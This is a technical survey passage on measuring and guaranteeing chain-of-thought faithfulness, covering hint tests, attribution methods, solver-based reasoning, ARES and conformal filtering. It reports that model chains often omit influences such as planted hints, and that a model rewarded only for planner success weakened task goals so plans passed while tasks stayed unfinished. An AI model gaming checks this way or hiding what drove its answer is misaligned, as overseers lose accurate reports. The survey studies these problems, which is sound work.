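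But if a chain can mention the hint, the probability of at least one mention rises with k. If each chain mentions the hint independently 13 per cent of the time, the probability for 16 chains is 1 − 0.87^16, or about 0.89. A user who reads one chain would still see no mention of the hint in 87 per cent of cases. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the curve stays nearly flat for two less conspicuous kinds of hint, and they think it would not if the mentions were due to chance. It would also stay flat if the probability of a mention were close to zero.

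Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect of the hint itself from the effect of the text written under its influence. Let p(question, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer. The indirect effect of the hint is

p(question without hint, chain written with hint) − p(question without hint, chain written without hint).

Neither question in this comparison contains the hint, so any difference must come from the chain. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect, measured by adding the hint while keeping the original chain, was often about as large.

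This shows that the chain helps produce the answer, but not that it reports why the model wrote that chain. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to invent three arguments for B, and those arguments then make the model more likely to answer B. The indirect effect would be large, but a reader still wouldn't know that the professor's opinion mattered. Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out an influence doesn't by itself prove the stated reasoning false, but it does show that the chain is incomplete. To someone deciding whether to trust the answer, that omission may matter more than anything in the text.

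Their own scoring was also weak. The model that judged whether chains mentioned the hint found only 31 per cent of the real mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. They got the same outcome when they repeated two of their other tests on chains that contain none of the hint's words. The scoring errors are more likely to affect the mediation result, because a chain that does mention the professor will naturally carry the professor's influence.

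### Comparing stated reasons with measured influence

Planting a hint shows only whether the text mentions that hint. Two other methods measure the influence of everything in the question and compare that influence with the explanation.

CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, applies feature attribution to both the answer and the explanation. It first computes a SHAP score for each input token's contribution to the answer. It then computes the input tokens' contributions to each token of the explanation, combines these into one set of scores, and measures how closely that set agrees with the scores for the answer. In the alarm example, d has a score of 1/4 for the answer. If a model would write the same explanation whatever the value of d, d would have a score of zero for the explanation, and CC-SHAP would measure the mismatch.

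CC-SHAP doesn't account for the meaning of the explanation. The sentences "d cancels the veto" and "d triggers the veto" could depend on the input tokens in the same way, and their scores would then agree equally well with the answer's. The scores are also rough, because Parcalabescu and Frank estimate them from only 2p + 1 random masks for p tokens, far fewer than Goldwasser and Hooker's formula requires even for the alarm.

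Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all the existing tests, including their own, CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency (agreement among a model's outputs) rather than faithfulness. A model could pass such tests while using unrelated internal processes for its answers and its explanations. They still think CC-SHAP comes closer to the model's internals because it needs no specially edited inputs. This is doubtful, since SHAP itself edits the input by masking tokens. When they ran the tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely, so at most one test can be a good measure of faithfulness.

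Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure faithfulness using concepts instead of tokens. Suppose a question describes a job applicant's experience and gender and asks whether to hire her. They change the gender, leave the rest alone and measure how much the model's answers shift. They also record how often its explanations imply that gender influenced the answer. After doing this for every concept, they check how well the measured effects match the implied ones. A faithful model's explanations frequently cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite those with negligible effects.

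Unlike the hint test, this method can detect invented causes. If the explanations always cite experience but changing it doesn't change the answer, the score falls. The method can also detect omissions that matter in practice, such as unmentioned bias, without planting anything artificial.

Changing one concept at a time can miss the effects of concepts that interact. With all four of the alarm's features on, an accurate explanation would be that c is a veto and d cancels it. But switching off c alone has no effect, so the method could count the mention of c against the explanation. The score also describes the explanations a model tends to give for a question, and any particular explanation may be much better or worse than average.

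### How well detectors identify unfaithful chains

Users usually want to know whether the particular chain they are reading is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven ways of judging this. The benchmark contains over 1,000 chains from four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions, and two experts labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful. About a third were unfaithful. Of the unfaithful chains, 185 led to correct answers, while 189 faithful chains led to wrong ones, so the correctness of an answer is a poor guide to whether its chain is faithful.

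Shen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags. The best method uses a strong language model to judge the whole chain. Shen and colleagues say such judges typically score 65 to 77, but in their results this method ranges from 41.6 to 79.2 across the 16 combinations of model and subject. It averages 74 on chains from LLaMA3.1-8B and 47 on chains from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They suggest that chains from stronger models may be harder to judge because they are more polished, but F1 scores also tend to be lower when fewer chains are unfaithful.

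Methods that interfere with the chain or track the model's output probabilities did worse. On mathematics problems, the experts marked 26 per cent of the chains from Qwen2.5-7B as unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every chain would score 41. Only one of these seven methods scored higher, at 59. It inserts a mistake into the chain and checks whether the answer changes.

The experts who labelled the chains in these comparisons could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided justifications. They would probably have labelled a fluent chain "faithful" even if it had nothing to do with the model's computation. A language model that reads the text for similar signs therefore has an advantage over a method that tests whether the answer depends on the text, even if that method is better at detecting dependence.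 The benchmark measures how well detectors reproduce expert judgements of the text, which Jacovi and Goldberg would regard as evidence about plausibility.

### Why these measurements are not certificates

A stability certificate depends on whether a prediction changes, which can be determined without dispute. In tests with hints, the outcome depends on how the responses are scored. Young's two scoring methods give results that differ by 12.9 percentage points. If his 10,276 cases were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the sampling error below 1.4 points with 95 per cent confidence, so running more trials would not resolve the main uncertainty.

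With a fixed scoring rule, one could certify that a model acknowledges a certain kind of hint at least half the time on a certain kind of question. But this would guarantee only an average for that hint, and it would not cover influences that nobody thought to plant. One can list every patch that an explanation of an image leaves out, but not everything that might have influenced a chain of thought.

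Researchers who want guarantees therefore mostly check properties that can be verified without knowing how the model produced its answer, such as whether each step follows from earlier ones. Others have the model write its reasoning as a program and let a solver compute the answer, so the answer depends on the written reasoning by construction.

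## Reasoning translated into a program and run by a solver

A language model's answer may not depend on the chain of thought that precedes it. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by having the model write its reasoning as a program, which a separate solver runs to produce the answer. Eric Wong, one of the co-authors, also worked on both stability methods.

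### From question to program to answer

The method, Faithful CoT, has two stages. In the translation stage, the language model splits the question into sub-questions and writes code to answer each one. It also records which earlier sub-questions each sub-question depends on and what in the original question supports it. The code is in Python for arithmetic problems, Datalog (a language for facts and rules) for some questions that combine several facts, and a planning language for robot tasks. In the problem-solving stage, a deterministic solver, which always returns the same result for the same program, runs the code to compute the answer.

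Take this problem: a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells 10 rolls and gives half of the rest to a neighbour. How many does she keep? The model might write:

```
# 1. How many rolls does she make? (3 trays of 12)
made = 3 * 12
# 2. How many remain after the sale? (depends on 1; she sells 10)
rest = made - 10
# 3. How many does she give away? (depends on 2; half of the rest)
given = rest / 2
# 4. How many does she keep? (depends on 2 and 3)
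answer = rest - given
```

Python computes 36, 26, 13 and finally 13, which is the answer. It skips the lines that begin with #, which are comments for human readers.

### What the guarantee covers

This method guarantees that the answer is the result of running the displayed program. The solver receives only the program, so anything in the question, including a planted hint, can affect the answer only through the program. In Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis, the direct effect of a hint would be zero by construction. Silent error correction is also impossible, because Python calculates with the values written in the program.

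This guarantee also holds for bad programs. If the model writes `given = made / 2` in the third step, Python subtracts 18 from 26 and returns 8. The program still explains where the 8 came from, but it no longer matches the question or its own comment about half of the rest. The guarantee doesn't cover the comments, which are the part most people would read. The one-line program `answer = 13` also satisfies the guarantee, although it explains nothing.

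The guarantee also does not cover why the model wrote this program rather than another. If the prompt contained a remark that the answer is 8, the model might have chosen the faulty line because it leads to 8, and a careful reader of the program would find the mistake without learning what caused it.

The method ensures faithfulness only in its second stage, when the solver runs the program, although Lyu (2024) claims in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* that it ensures faithful explanations. Lyu calls the translation "stochastic" in the same thesis, and the University of Pennsylvania's project page, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, lists the interpretability of the translation stage as the remaining challenge.

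### Accuracy with the models of 2023

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Five datasets contain mathematical word problems, three contain questions that require several facts, one contains household tasks for a robot to plan, and one contains questions about how two people in a story are related. Faithful CoT was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine datasets. The average relative gains in accuracy were 6.3 per cent for mathematics, 5.5 per cent for questions requiring several facts, 3.4 per cent for planning and 21.4 per cent for family relations.

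Most of this depended on the solver. In an ablation, Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and had Codex write the program and then state the answer itself. Accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 22.9 points on questions about dates and by 19.4 points on questions about family relations. It rose by 2.9 points on the robot tasks, where the answer is a list of actions that closely follows the steps of the program. So Codex could often write a correct program but not execute it correctly.

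Removing the comments made little difference on three of these four datasets but a large difference on family relations, so it is unwise to read the comments as the model's reasons for writing the code.

These results are for 2023 models, and later models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes, so a solver probably adds less accuracy now. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) already found an ordinary chain of thought more accurate than the solver-based methods it tested, but warned that these chains may be unfaithful. The guarantee does not weaken as models improve, so it is now a better reason than accuracy to use a solver.

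### Logic-LM and its condition

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applies the same division of labour to logic puzzles. A language model translates the puzzle into one of four formal languages, a solver suited to that language solves it, and an interpreter turns the result back into ordinary language. With the models of the time, this improved on ordinary chain of thought by an average of 18.4 per cent across five datasets.

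Pan and colleagues say that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". But the solver's result follows from the formulation even if the formulation is incorrect. Correctness matters for a separate claim, that the result also answers the original puzzle.

The alarm from the earlier sections sounds when a and b are on, unless c is on and d is off. Suppose all four are on, and the model leaves out d when it translates the rule, writing "a AND b AND NOT c". The solver then proves that the alarm is silent. This proof is valid for the translated rule, but under the original rule the alarm sounds. If the model leaves out both c and d, the solver correctly concludes that the alarm sounds, but from the wrong rule. A correct answer therefore does not show that the translation was correct.

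The last stage, interpreting the solver's output, can also weaken the guarantee. Fixed rules can turn "entailed" into "true", but for harder outputs Pan and colleagues use a language model, which adds another step that nobody has proved correct. For example, the model might receive a list that ranks a convertible first, a tractor second and a minivan third, and have to conclude that the convertible is the oldest.

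When the solver returns an error message, Logic-LM passes it to the language model and asks for a corrected formulation. This helps with formulas that break the rules of the solver's language, but not with the shortened alarm rule, because that rule runs without an error.

### Programs that run but do not fit the task

Later work has tried to make translation more reliable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LINC, which translates a problem several times and takes the most common answer. If each translation independently led to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority answer from three translations would be right 78 per cent of the time. But the errors are not independent if an ambiguous sentence misleads the model every time. The deterministic guarantee in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) still holds only if the program is correct, and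 the method relaxes strict logic when translation fails or the question has no unique answer.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often a program runs but does not fit the task. They used planning problems from PlanBench, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. A language model translates each problem into a formal specification of the possible actions, the starting position and the goal, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the planner succeeded and how often the specification also matched a reference version of the task.

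| Method | Planner succeeds | Specification also fits the task | Share of successes that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation alone | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Translation, then revision using the planner's errors | 49.8% | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Training that rewards only the planner's success | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

The first, second and last rows use the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the third presumably does too. Revision with error messages, as in Logic-LM, raised the planner's success rate by 15 points, but the share of specifications that fit the task rose by only about 10, so nearly a third of the apparent improvement came from solving specifications that did not fit the task.

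Rewarding only the planner's success made it succeed more often than with plain translation, but fewer specifications fit the task. The model writes the specification, so it can earn the reward by making the problem easier. Of the specifications that did not fit the task after this training, 38 per cent had a weakened goal. For example, if the task is to put a red block on a blue one and the blue one on a green one, the specification might mention only the red and blue blocks. The planner would then find a plan that satisfies the specification but leaves the task unfinished.

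Zhang and colleagues' own method trains one model to write a specification, predict whether the planner will succeed, and repair specifications that fail. They prove that the predicted score differs from true correctness by at most ε + δ on average, where δ is the error in predicting the planner's success and ε is how often that success disagrees with correctness. But ε is the translation gap, so the theorem is useful only if the gap is already small. Measuring the gap also requires a reference specification, which PlanBench supplies but a user with a new task does not have.

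The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Among specifications the planner could solve, the score ranked one that fit the task above one that did not about 89 per cent of the time. This is accurate enough to flag suspicious translations, but not to certify that a particular translation is correct.

*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate stage in which a language model turns the text into a graph, with rules and constraints as separate nodes. The model then selects the relevant part of the graph and sends it to one of three solvers. A user could check the graph for missing rules before any solver runs. On the five datasets from the Logic-LM paper, the system averaged 78.7 per cent, compared with 74.5 for Logic-LM and 69.6 for an ordinary chain of thought.

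However, the comparison figures are those Pan and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2023, while SymbolLKG uses a newer model, Llama 3.3, so the gain may come partly from the model as well as the graph. Translation can also lower accuracy. In the 2023 figures, GPT-4 scored 98.8 per cent on ProntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems, with an ordinary chain of thought but 83.2 per cent with Logic-LM, even though the solver makes no logical mistakes.

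Fan and colleagues acknowledge that misreadings of the text can reach the solver. They describe the result as valid but not necessarily sound, because the conclusion follows from premises that may be false.

### Checking a chain after the model has written it

Faithful CoT and Logic-LM work only if the model can express the whole question formally. Other systems let the model reason and answer in ordinary language, then translate its chain of thought into logic and check it. Chen, Cao and Pan (2025) train a small language model to extract the steps, which another language model or a solver then checks. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) also looks for the unstated premises that the steps rely on.

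In their example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The chain of thought says that Charlie is at most 18, that children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify, and that Charlie therefore qualifies. VeriCoT treats each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. A solver called Z3 checks whether the formula follows from the statements accepted so far or contradicts them.
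3. If it does neither, the language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. Z3 then checks that they are consistent with the accepted statements and that the step now follows.

For the claim that Charlie is at most 18, the missing premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. For the rule about children 18 or younger, the missing premise is a broader rule in the source document that covers everyone under 21. The chain passes if every step follows from a consistent set of premises. The premises must be consistent because contradictory premises imply every statement, including false ones.

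A pass proves that the formulas follow from the listed premises, but not that the formulas mean the same as the sentences or that the premises are true. For example, Feng and colleagues note that VeriCoT might list "the sky is purple" as a premise, and they use a language model as a judge to catch such cases.

If the chain had said that Charlie is at most 15, this would not have contradicted the premise about ages, because everyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. Feng and colleagues say that the solver would have found a contradiction, but the claim only fails to follow, so VeriCoT would look for a further premise. Logic alone would allow "Charlie is at most 15" as that premise, since it is consistent with everything accepted so far, so rejecting it would be left to the judge.

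The experiments confirm how much the added premises matter. Feng and colleagues checked reasoning chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter (artificial rule puzzles), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (tax law). The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Correct answers among passes | Correct answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
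| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Without added premises, only 3.3, 2.9 and 0.6 per cent of the chains passed, so nearly every pass depends on premises that one language model call supplied and another approved. For the tax questions, the judge rejected about one in six of the common-sense premises.

Passing VeriCoT's check is a useful sign that the answer to a puzzle is right, but it hardly changes the odds for the biomedical questions. Failing is weak evidence about the answers to the biomedical or tax questions. A chain with good reasoning can fail because the translation failed or because VeriCoT could not find a premise.

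### What a pass leaves open about the model

A solver that checks the text afterwards, as in VeriCoT, gives a weaker guarantee than one that computes the answer, as in Faithful CoT. In VeriCoT, the model produces the answer, and the chain may not have influenced it. Suppose a professor's opinion in the prompt leads a model to answer that Charlie qualifies, and the model then writes the valid argument above. The chain would pass the check without mentioning the professor.

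A faithful chain can also fail a logical check, since the check should reject a chain that accurately records the model's own mistake. The result is therefore evidence of whether the reasoning is valid, not of whether it reports what the model computed. To establish faithfulness, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends testing explanations against the model's internals, for instance by altering its internal activity.

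*NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) adds feature attribution, which brings the explanation somewhat closer to the model's own reasoning. The method changes the facts in the prompt to estimate which ones the model relied on when it wrote each step. It then uses a solver and a language model to check whether the step follows from all the facts in the prompt, and whether it follows from only those the model relied on. Suppose a model is given the alarm rule and the four switch positions, and writes that d cancels the veto. If it would write the same sentence whatever position the prompt gave for d, the step could pass the first check and fail the second.

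This connects the text to the model's behaviour, but the connection is only as reliable as the attribution. If the prompt states the same fact twice, removing either copy might change nothing, so the method could show no reliance on either. Pramanik and colleagues also score how much each step helps to reach the final answer, and combine the scores into a single measure of faithfulness. They report that this measure outperforms causal mediation and other existing tests on three question-answering datasets. The measure is promising, but the solver's logical guarantees do not extend to it.

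### When auditing the answer is enough

Someone who only needs to audit an answer may not care how the model arrived at it. Mathematicians accept a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Similarly, an official reviewing Charlie's claim needs to know whether Charlie qualifies under the rules. If the official can check the premises against official records and the source document, a valid argument is enough, even if the model was following the professor. The displayed program for the baker's rolls is even better for auditing, because a reader can compare its four short lines with the question while Python does the arithmetic.

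This reply seems right if the person can check the translation. That is easy for the rolls but much harder for a planning problem with dozens of conditions, where an omitted goal can go unnoticed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, between 6 and 36 per cent of the successful specifications did not fit the task, which suggests that users should still check the translation when the solver succeeds.

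The reply also assumes that the question has an answer independent of the model's judgement. A model might write a program that ranks job applicants by adding scores such as `experience = 7` and `communication = 4`. Anyone can verify the total of 11, but the model chose the 7 and the 4, and the applicant's gender may have influenced both. To test this, an auditor would have to change the gender in the application and see whether the model writes different numbers.

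## Statistical guarantees that reasoning steps follow from one another

A solver can check a reasoning step only after someone has translated it into logic, and the translation introduces many mistakes. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which leaves the steps in ordinary language and uses a language model to estimate how strongly the earlier claims support each one. ARES adapts the sampling algorithm for estimating stability rates, and Xue, Jin and Wong worked on both methods.

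### From features to claims

ARES divides a chain of thought into base claims, which it takes from the question and assumes are true, and derived claims, which are the steps the language model wrote. Given some claims as premises and another as a hypothesis, an entailment model scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the premises imply the hypothesis.

An entailment model can check each step against everything before it, but this is reliable only until the first mistake. A later step may follow from a false one and get a high score although nothing true supports it, which You et al. call a propagated error. Checking each step against the base claims alone avoids false premises, but the model then has to judge everything between the question and the step in a single inference. A perfect entailment model could do this, since whatever follows from sound steps also follows from the base claims, but real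 ones often fail on long chains.

ARES therefore checks each step against random sets of earlier claims, in which well-supported claims appear often and doubtful ones seldom. The step's score, its entailment stability, is the average result. The parts correspond to those of the stability rate as follows:

| | Stability rate | Entailment stability |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | feature | claim |
| What varies | mask | set of accepted premises |
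| How it is drawn | every addition within the radius equally likely | each claim accepted according to its estimated soundness |
| Outcome of one trial | prediction unchanged or changed | entailment score from 0 to 1 |
| Model that runs | the classifier being explained | a separate entailment model |

Jin and colleagues can give every addition equal weight because a feature is neither true nor false. Equal weights would not work for claims, because if each earlier step were used as a premise half the time, a step that relies on one of them would score about one half whether that earlier step was true or false.

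### A chain with one false step

Take the baker again, who makes 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells 10 and gives half of the rest to a neighbour. Suppose a language model writes:

1. She makes 36 rolls.
2. After the sale, 28 rolls are left.
3. She keeps half of the 28, which is 14.
4. She made three dozen rolls.

Step 2 is false, because 26 rolls are left. Step 3 relies on it, and step 4 relies only on step 1.

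ARES goes through the chain many times. In each run, it first includes each base claim as a premise with a probability that the user sets, here 1. Then, for each step in order, the entailment model scores the claim against the premises accepted so far in that run. ARES records the score and accepts the claim as a premise for later steps with a probability equal to that score. After the last run, it averages the recorded scores for each step.

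Suppose the entailment model gives step 2 a score of 0.1, and gives step 3 a score of 1 if step 2 is among the premises and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Scores across the runs | ARES score | Score from all earlier claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | always 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 in a tenth of runs, 0 in the rest | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | always 1 | 1 | 1 |

Step 3's score drops because only a tenth of the runs include the premise it needs. Step 4 comes after the mistake, but its score does not drop.

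In the runs that accept step 2, the premises contradict one another, since 36 minus 10 is not 28. Unlike VeriCoT, ARES does not check for such contradictions. It relies on the entailment model to read the premises as a person would, instead of treating every later claim as proven by the contradiction.

Weiqiu You and colleagues built the ClaimTrees dataset to test this behaviour. Each chain applies rules such as "from VD, derive H3". The researchers remove one rule from the question, so the step that needs it and every later step are unsound. In their example, step 7 uses a rule that does not exist, and step 8 applies a real rule to step 7's result. Checking step 8 against all earlier claims gives it a score of 1, while ARES gives it 0.

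The two correct steps before the mistake score only 0.79 and 0.82. This may be because You et al. include each base claim with probability 0.95 rather than 1. If a step ultimately depends on 20 base claims, all 20 are included in only 36 per cent of runs, so a low score can reflect a missing premise instead of a mistake. In their comparison on ClaimTrees, including every base claim worked best with a graded entailment model.

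### The sampling bound

The exact score would require every possible set of earlier claims, and the number of sets doubles with each claim. You and colleagues prove that random runs come close. If a chain has m derived steps and

N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, all m estimated scores lie within ε of the exact ones. For ten steps with ε = δ = 0.1, this requires ln(200)/0.02, or 265 runs.

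As with features, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the estimate for one step is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The probability that this happens for at least one of the m steps is at most the sum, 2me^(−2Nε²), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound. Steps within a run may depend on one another, because Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the runs be independent, and summing the error probabilities requires no independence.

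Long chains need relatively few extra runs because m, the number of steps, appears inside a logarithm. Fifty steps need 346 runs. The bound on DebugML omits m, which gives 150 runs but covers only one step chosen in advance.

### Two misprinted formulas

The printed formulas for the probability of a premise set do not match the algorithm. For a base claim with probability p of inclusion, the correct factor is p if the set includes the claim and 1 − p if it does not. With α equal to 1 for an included claim and 0 for an excluded one, this is

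p^α · (1 − p)^(1−α).

You et al. print α as both exponents. With p = 0.95, an included claim then gets the factor 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and an excluded claim gets 1. Under the formula as printed, a nearly certain claim would almost always be excluded.

For derived claims, they multiply by the entailment score whether or not the set includes the claim. Step 2 of the baker's chain would then be accepted with probability 0.1 and rejected with probability 0.1, which sum to 0.2 instead of 1. The DebugML post corrects the first formula but multiplies by 1 for a rejected claim when it should multiply by 0.9.

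These mistakes do not affect the guarantee. The algorithm accepts each claim by a random draw with the stated probability, so it rejects the claim with the remaining probability. The theorem is about averages over those draws. But anyone computing exact scores from the printed formulas would get wrong answers.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate guarantees that an estimate is close to a score defined by the entailment model. If an entailment model returned 1 for every question, every step of every chain would have an exact score of 1, and the estimates would match it perfectly. In practice, You et al. report that Qwen3-4B, one of their two entailment models, frequently accepts whatever claim comes next.

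The scores also depend partly on a convention for converting labels to numbers, and more sampling cannot show which conversion is right. The entailment model picks one of seven labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and the researchers convert "likely" to 0.8. If each of ten steps is "likely" given the one before and impossible without it, the last step scores 0.8^10, or about 0.11. If "likely" became 0.9 instead, the last step would score about 0.35.

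A recipe example from DebugML shows how errors in the entailment model affect the certified score. In a chain of cooking steps with a missing ingredient, ARES gives "cook the tomatoes" a score of 0.01. The next step, scooping the cooked tomatoes from the pan, depends on that step but scores 0.21. The entailment model evidently accepts the scooping step in some runs where the tomatoes have not been cooked.

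Classifying steps as mistakes also requires a threshold, and steps that score below it count as mistakes. You et al. choose the threshold on labelled chains and test it on others. The accuracy of the classifications is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not guarantee.

### How well ARES finds mistakes

The headline figure is a Macro-F1 of 72.1 per cent, averaged over four benchmarks. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for identifying sound steps and one for identifying unsound ones. PRMBench and DeltaBench contain more natural reasoning, with much longer chains in DeltaBench. ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes are synthetic. The 72.1 per cent comes from using GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. With Qwen3-4B the average is about 59, still the best of any method, but the results are mixed:

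| Benchmark | ARES with GPT-4o-mini | Best alternative | ARES with Qwen3-4B | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 64.0 | 64.3 (plain judge) | 63.6 | 67.5 (plain judge) |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 69.9 (all earlier claims) | 49.8 | 57.9 (base claims only) |
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 62.8 (plain judge) | 72.3 | 52.1 (base claims only) |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 58.9 (base claims only) | 51.7 | 60.1 (pairwise contradictions) |

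The plain judge is the same language model, asked to mark every step of the chain at once. On PRMBench, it does slightly better than ARES with GPT-4o-mini and clearly better with Qwen3-4B. The GPT-4o-mini difference is well within the variation between test splits. You et al. count ARES as the top performer in five of the eight settings, but by Macro-F1 alone it is first in four.

ARES's large gains are on ClaimTrees, where its Macro-F1 stays at 89 per cent or above for chains of up to 50 steps, while the alternatives fall to between 30 and 40 per cent. But You and colleagues designed ClaimTrees around propagated errors. The natural benchmarks contain fewer such errors, and annotators often left them unlabelled, so catching them does little to raise a method's score. This makes it hard to tell how much ARES would help with the reasoning that people want to check in practice. The entailment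 models are also small by current standards, and a stronger one might improve the plain judge as much as ARES.

You and colleagues also tested whether each method could tell a correct chain from PRMBench from a corrupted version of it. When the chains were compared by the score of their last step, ARES chose correctly 66 per cent of the time and the next-best method 31 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the other methods probably gave both chains the same score, with ties counted as errors. When the chains were compared by their average score over all steps, ARES chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, and checking each step against all earlier claims did so 79 per cent of the time.

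### What it costs

A ten-step chain with 265 runs would take 2,650 calls to the entailment model, but many runs contain the same premises, so the software reuses earlier results. In experiments by You and colleagues, the method needed between 3 and 31 per cent of the theoretical number of calls. The share was highest on DeltaBench, where the entailment model was least certain. If the model only output 0 or 1 and the base claims were always included, one call per step would be enough.

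They also tried ε = 0.4, which cuts the runs for ten steps from 265 to 17. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, Macro-F1 fell only from 93.1 to 92.2. On PRMBench it fell from 64.0 to 59.5, which they do not consider significant, though the drop is larger than the margin between ARES and the plain judge. ARES can thus still be a good detector at this tolerance, even though its guarantee is almost uninformative, since an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with any score from 0.1 to 0.9.

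Someone must also divide the chain into claims before ARES can be used. If a single claim contains a correct statement and a false one, ARES cannot identify which is false.

### Removing doubtful steps

ARES needs no labelled examples to compute its scores, but its guarantee does not cover whether people would judge the reasoning correct. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) collect human judgements of some reasoning chains and use them to decide how much to delete from new ones, so that what remains is correct with a probability the user chooses.

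The guarantees come from conformal prediction, which uses past examples to set a threshold so that a new example meets a requirement with a stated probability. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024 by splitting an answer into claims, scoring the confidence of each and deleting those below the threshold. This suits a biography, where one can check a date of birth without checking the place of birth. But in a mathematical argument, it can delete a step that a later step depends on.

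Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require what they call coherent factuality. Each remaining claim must be deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. This is step soundness, with people as the judges of what is deducible. The filter works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and draws a dependency graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it.
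2. Each claim gets a risk score. The researchers have GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and count how often the claim reappears. A claim that rarely reappears is risky.
3. For any risk threshold, the filter keeps the claims at or below it, then deletes every claim that relies, directly or indirectly, on a deleted one.

In the baker's chain, suppose step 2 has a risk of 0.6 and the other steps have risks of 0.2 or less. At a threshold of 0.4, a filter that treats claims separately deletes step 2 but keeps step 3, which then refers to 28 rolls that appear nowhere else. A filter that uses the graph also removes step 3, leaving steps 1 and 4.

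### Setting the threshold

Raising the threshold keeps more claims, and eventually these may include a mistake. In the baker example, this happens at 0.6. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use human annotations to find the threshold where this happens in each of 50 calibration problems. For a target of 90 per cent, the rule amounts to sorting these 50 thresholds and filtering new claims with a threshold below the fifth lowest.

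The guarantee follows from a counting argument. A new answer goes wrong only if its own point of failure lies below the cut-off, which means that it is among the five lowest of the 51 values. If the new problem is exchangeable with the calibration problems, meaning that every ordering of the 51 is equally likely, the chance of this is at most 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. In general, with n calibration problems and a permitted error rate α,

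1 − α ≤ Pr(remaining claims are coherent) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound holds however bad the dependency graphs are. A poor graph leaves unsupported claims in the calibration answers, and annotators mark these as failures, so the cut-off becomes stricter and the filter removes more claims. The upper bound, which ensures that the filter is not needlessly strict, does require good graphs. It also requires every unfiltered answer to contain a mistake.

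This protection depends on annotators judging the filtered answers directly. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also use a procedure that needs less annotation. Annotators judge each claim once, assuming everything it relies on is true, and the graph determines whether a set of claims is coherent. If the graph omits a dependency, this procedure can miss the gap. When they calibrated on these labels for MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested on labels from judging the filtered answers directly, the results stayed within both bounds. By their definition, the first ten graphs from GPT-4o were all adequate, but only four of the first ten from Llama-3.1-70B were.

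### What 90 per cent means

On MATH, the filter reached 90 per cent coherent factuality while keeping close to 80 per cent of the claims. But it may delete the claims the user wanted, and at this setting only 64 per cent of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer. An empty output also satisfies the guarantee, as does a series of true statements that don't address the question.

A filtered answer can still be useful as a starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the remaining claims back to the model and asked it to complete the solution. With a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, this reduced the share of wrong solutions from 28 per cent to 10 per cent. When the claims came from the filter that does not use a graph, the share fell only to 26 per cent, presumably because the model had to work from an argument with missing steps.

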